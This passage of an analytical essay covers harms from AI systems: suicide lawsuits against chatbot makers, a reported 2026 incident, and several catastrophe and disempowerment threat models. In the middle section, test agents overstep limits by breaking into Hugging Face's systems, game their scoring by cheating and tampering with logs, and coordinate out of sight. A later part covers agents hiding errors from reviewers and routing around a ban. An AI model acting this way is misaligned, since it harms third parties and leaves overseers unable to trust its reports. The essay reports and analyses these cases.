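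The most serious claims about chatbots and validation appear in lawsuits over deaths. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so that case did not establish whether the chatbot caused his death.

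Both families blame the companies' design choices. Neither has to prove that a chatbot wanted their son to die, but they do have to show that the design contributed to the death, which is difficult when someone was already in distress. Sharma and colleagues' study can't provide that evidence because it didn't follow anyone after a conversation ended.

### Agents that acted for themselves

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been giving them cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

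According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on any of the problems. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, partly by tampering with logs. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that the agents' attack on Hugging Face was part of their research into how to exploit the scoring system.

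An employee at Meta exposed the data by following an agent's advice. At Hugging Face, the agents carried out the attack themselves, without anyone needing to believe an output. Over-reliance on advice explains very little of that attack, although people made it possible by setting the problems and failing to contain the agents.

The agents probably intended the break-in as a means of getting their answers accepted. If the scoring program had been certain to accept those answers, the agents would have had no apparent reason to attack anyone. Nothing in the published accounts suggests malice towards Hugging Face.

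That reading relies partly on what the agents wrote about their own reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted. There was also far too much material for people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying, but reported that they were "not confident we would have detected it" if it had.

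### Where the errors fall

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors. If 200 of the 2,000 errors get through, 0.2 per cent of outputs do harm. But 90 per cent is an average. Reviewers might catch every error in nine-tenths of the cases and none in the remaining tenth, perhaps because those cases depend on records they can't see. It then matters where the errors fall:

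| | Errors spread evenly | Errors only where reviewers are blind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 1,800 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of all outputs | 0.2% | 2% |

The system is equally accurate in both columns, yet ten times as many people are harmed in the second. An employer who tested the reviewers with randomly planted errors would measure a 90 per cent catch rate in both cases.

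A goal weakens human review mainly by giving an agent a reason to put its errors where reviewers will miss them. The agent has this reason if it does better when nobody catches its errors and it can tell which ones reviewers will miss. It could also tamper with logs so that reviewers miss more errors.

Even without a goal, a system's errors can collect where reviewers tend to miss them. Users are least likely to reject a chatbot's errors when they are flattering, so training on approval tends to preserve those errors. But that training can only favour errors that got past the raters at the time. If reviewers introduce a new check, a chatbot's habits stay the same until someone retrains it, whereas an agent with a goal can look for a way around the check right away.

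A goal can also make a problem persist after someone corrects it. When the bank repairs the payee's account dates, the fraud score falls and that fault is gone. But if the bank forbids the payments agent from freezing accounts, the agent still has a reason to delay the customer's payment. In the earlier example, freezing her account was worth 0.95 to the agent and leaving it alone was worth 0.7. Suppose the agent can prevent fraud just as well by demanding a week's worth of extra documents, with a penalty of 0.07. That option is worth 0.93, so the agent chooses it once freezes are forbidden, and the customer still misses her deadline.

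After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Goals also allow systems to coordinate, though systems without goals can still fail together. Suppose 100 banks each use a fraud program that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly each day. If the failures are independent, an average of one program fails each day, and the chance that ten fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 banks use the same program, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together every few months.

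One hundred copies of a fraud score can all repeat the same mistake, but agents can also divide up the work, pass on what they learn, and help each other hide mistakes. In the METR investigation, one agent wrote "We should obey collective", stalled, and then apparently agreed to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task but give the other agents a result they could use.

### Could a catastrophe happen without goals?

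The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that goals make AI an existential danger, meaning a danger to humanity's whole future. His report concerns systems that plan, outperform people at tasks that confer power, such as science and strategy, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Power is useful for almost any goal, so such a system with a badly chosen goal might seek power and resist attempts to stop it, which radioactive contamination doesn't do even when it spreads.

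Carlsmith originally estimated the risk by 2070 as

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent

He thought it 65 per cent likely that such systems would become feasible and, if so, 80 per cent likely that people would have strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive. The last three figures are the chances that some of the systems would seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, that this power-seeking would grow until nearly everyone had lost power, and that the result would be an existential catastrophe. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

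His estimate covers only disasters caused by power-seeking machines, so we can't use it to judge how likely a disaster without machine goals is. Anyone claiming that machine planning is necessary for catastrophe would have to rule out the other ways one could happen.

People could supply the planning instead. The people who built and directed Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did the planning that the worm could not. A government could use a much more capable program in the same way. A resulting catastrophe would satisfy the catastrophe claim as worded, because it would need no intent in the machine. But it would still need intent in people, so it would not support the idea that mistakes alone could cause a catastrophe.

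*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a disaster that nobody plans. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow, until people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers, and the outcome is the same.

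Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up with them. In the disaster story, competition keeps the process going by removing any company that tries to slow down, so making one company's AI safe would not be enough to prevent the disaster.

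Critch's story shows that a disaster can happen without anyone wanting it, but the companies in it still have goals. They pursue production, and the loss of drinking water is a side effect. His argument therefore supports the possibility of catastrophe without malice or any intent to cause it more strongly than it supports the possibility of catastrophe from systems like the fraud score.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) depends less on machines' goals. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI would gradually replace people in the economy and culture, and people would lose influence over institutions that no longer needed them. An employer must offer workers something while it depends on their labour, but has less reason to once software does the work. Some of that software could be predictors with no goals, although human employers would still be seeking profit.

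Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI might come first. If such teams outcompeted people working alone but expressed the workers' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want even with people still involved in it. Their conversation data can't confirm this, because a person's distorted belief about a partner doesn't show that people would lose control over an economy.

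In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that no AI will be an insatiable agent bent on acquiring resources. Even so, he argues, disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and accidents could make one another worse until together they amounted to a catastrophe. He adds that AI could cause more accidental harm than people while making fewer mistakes, if one failure brought down a whole connected system. Bales argues only that this scenario is plausible enough to investigate, and it still includes malicious people and more limited agents.

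Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, comes closest to extending the nurse's case to a whole society. His *Layers of lawyers and liars* predicts a "zero-agency catastrophe", in which people trust language models as they would trust other people, and act on what they read. His example is Soundslice, a company that scans sheet music. A chatbot kept telling people that Soundslice could read a kind of notation it didn't support. Many of them uploaded that notation, and the company eventually added the feature. The case shows that false outputs can change the world without a goal behind them. But the company knew the claim was false and chose to make it true, and nobody was hurt. Butterick's catastrophe would require many errors to add up, when they might instead cancel out or lead people to stop trusting the source.

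### Wouldn't people notice and correct the errors?

The main objection to the catastrophe claim is that when an error doesn't come from a machine's goal, people usually notice and correct it, because no system is trying to hide the error or resist the repair. OpenAI withdrew the update that made its chatbot flatter users when it became an embarrassment. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share prices in minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

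Sienicki and Sienicki strengthen the objection by arguing that people live in many places and in different conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Handing decisions to machines is also not permanent disempowerment if people can take those decisions back. An argument for either outcome has to explain why survival, adaptation and repair would all fail.

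Speed is one possible explanation. Exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. If Petrov's superiors had believed the satellite warning and launched, discovering the error an hour later would have saved very few people. But a disaster can happen this fast only if people have already built weapons that leave almost no time for checking.

Slower errors could become permanent if institutions lost the means to correct them. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else. Suppose an automated benefits office saves the government £10 million a year but wrongly costs claimants £30 million:

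| | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of going back to human caseworkers | £5 million | £200 million |
| Yearly gain to society from going back | £20 million | £20 million |
| Time needed to recover the cost | 3 months | 10 years |
| Yearly effect on the government's budget | −£10 million | −£10 million |

After ten years, the experienced staff have left and their records are out of date. Going back would still benefit society, but it would take ten years to pay for itself. The last row shows that the government may also lack a motive to go back, because a minister who considers only the budget would keep the faulty system even in the first year, when replacing it would be cheap.

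Competition can weaken the motive further. In one version of Critch's story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Chatbot developers face similar pressure because users prefer chatbots that agree with them, so a company that makes its chatbot more critical may lose customers to one that doesn't.

These pressures are real, but in the best-documented cases they delayed correction without preventing it. The Post Office and the Australian government both had reasons to keep collecting false debts, but journalists, claimants, judges and others outside those institutions eventually stopped them. They needed years, evidence that the institutions had not destroyed, and courts that could still rule against a government. To become a catastrophe, a slow error would have to disable that outside correction as well. Critch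 and Kulveit each describe how this might happen, but neither has an example of AI causing it across a whole society.
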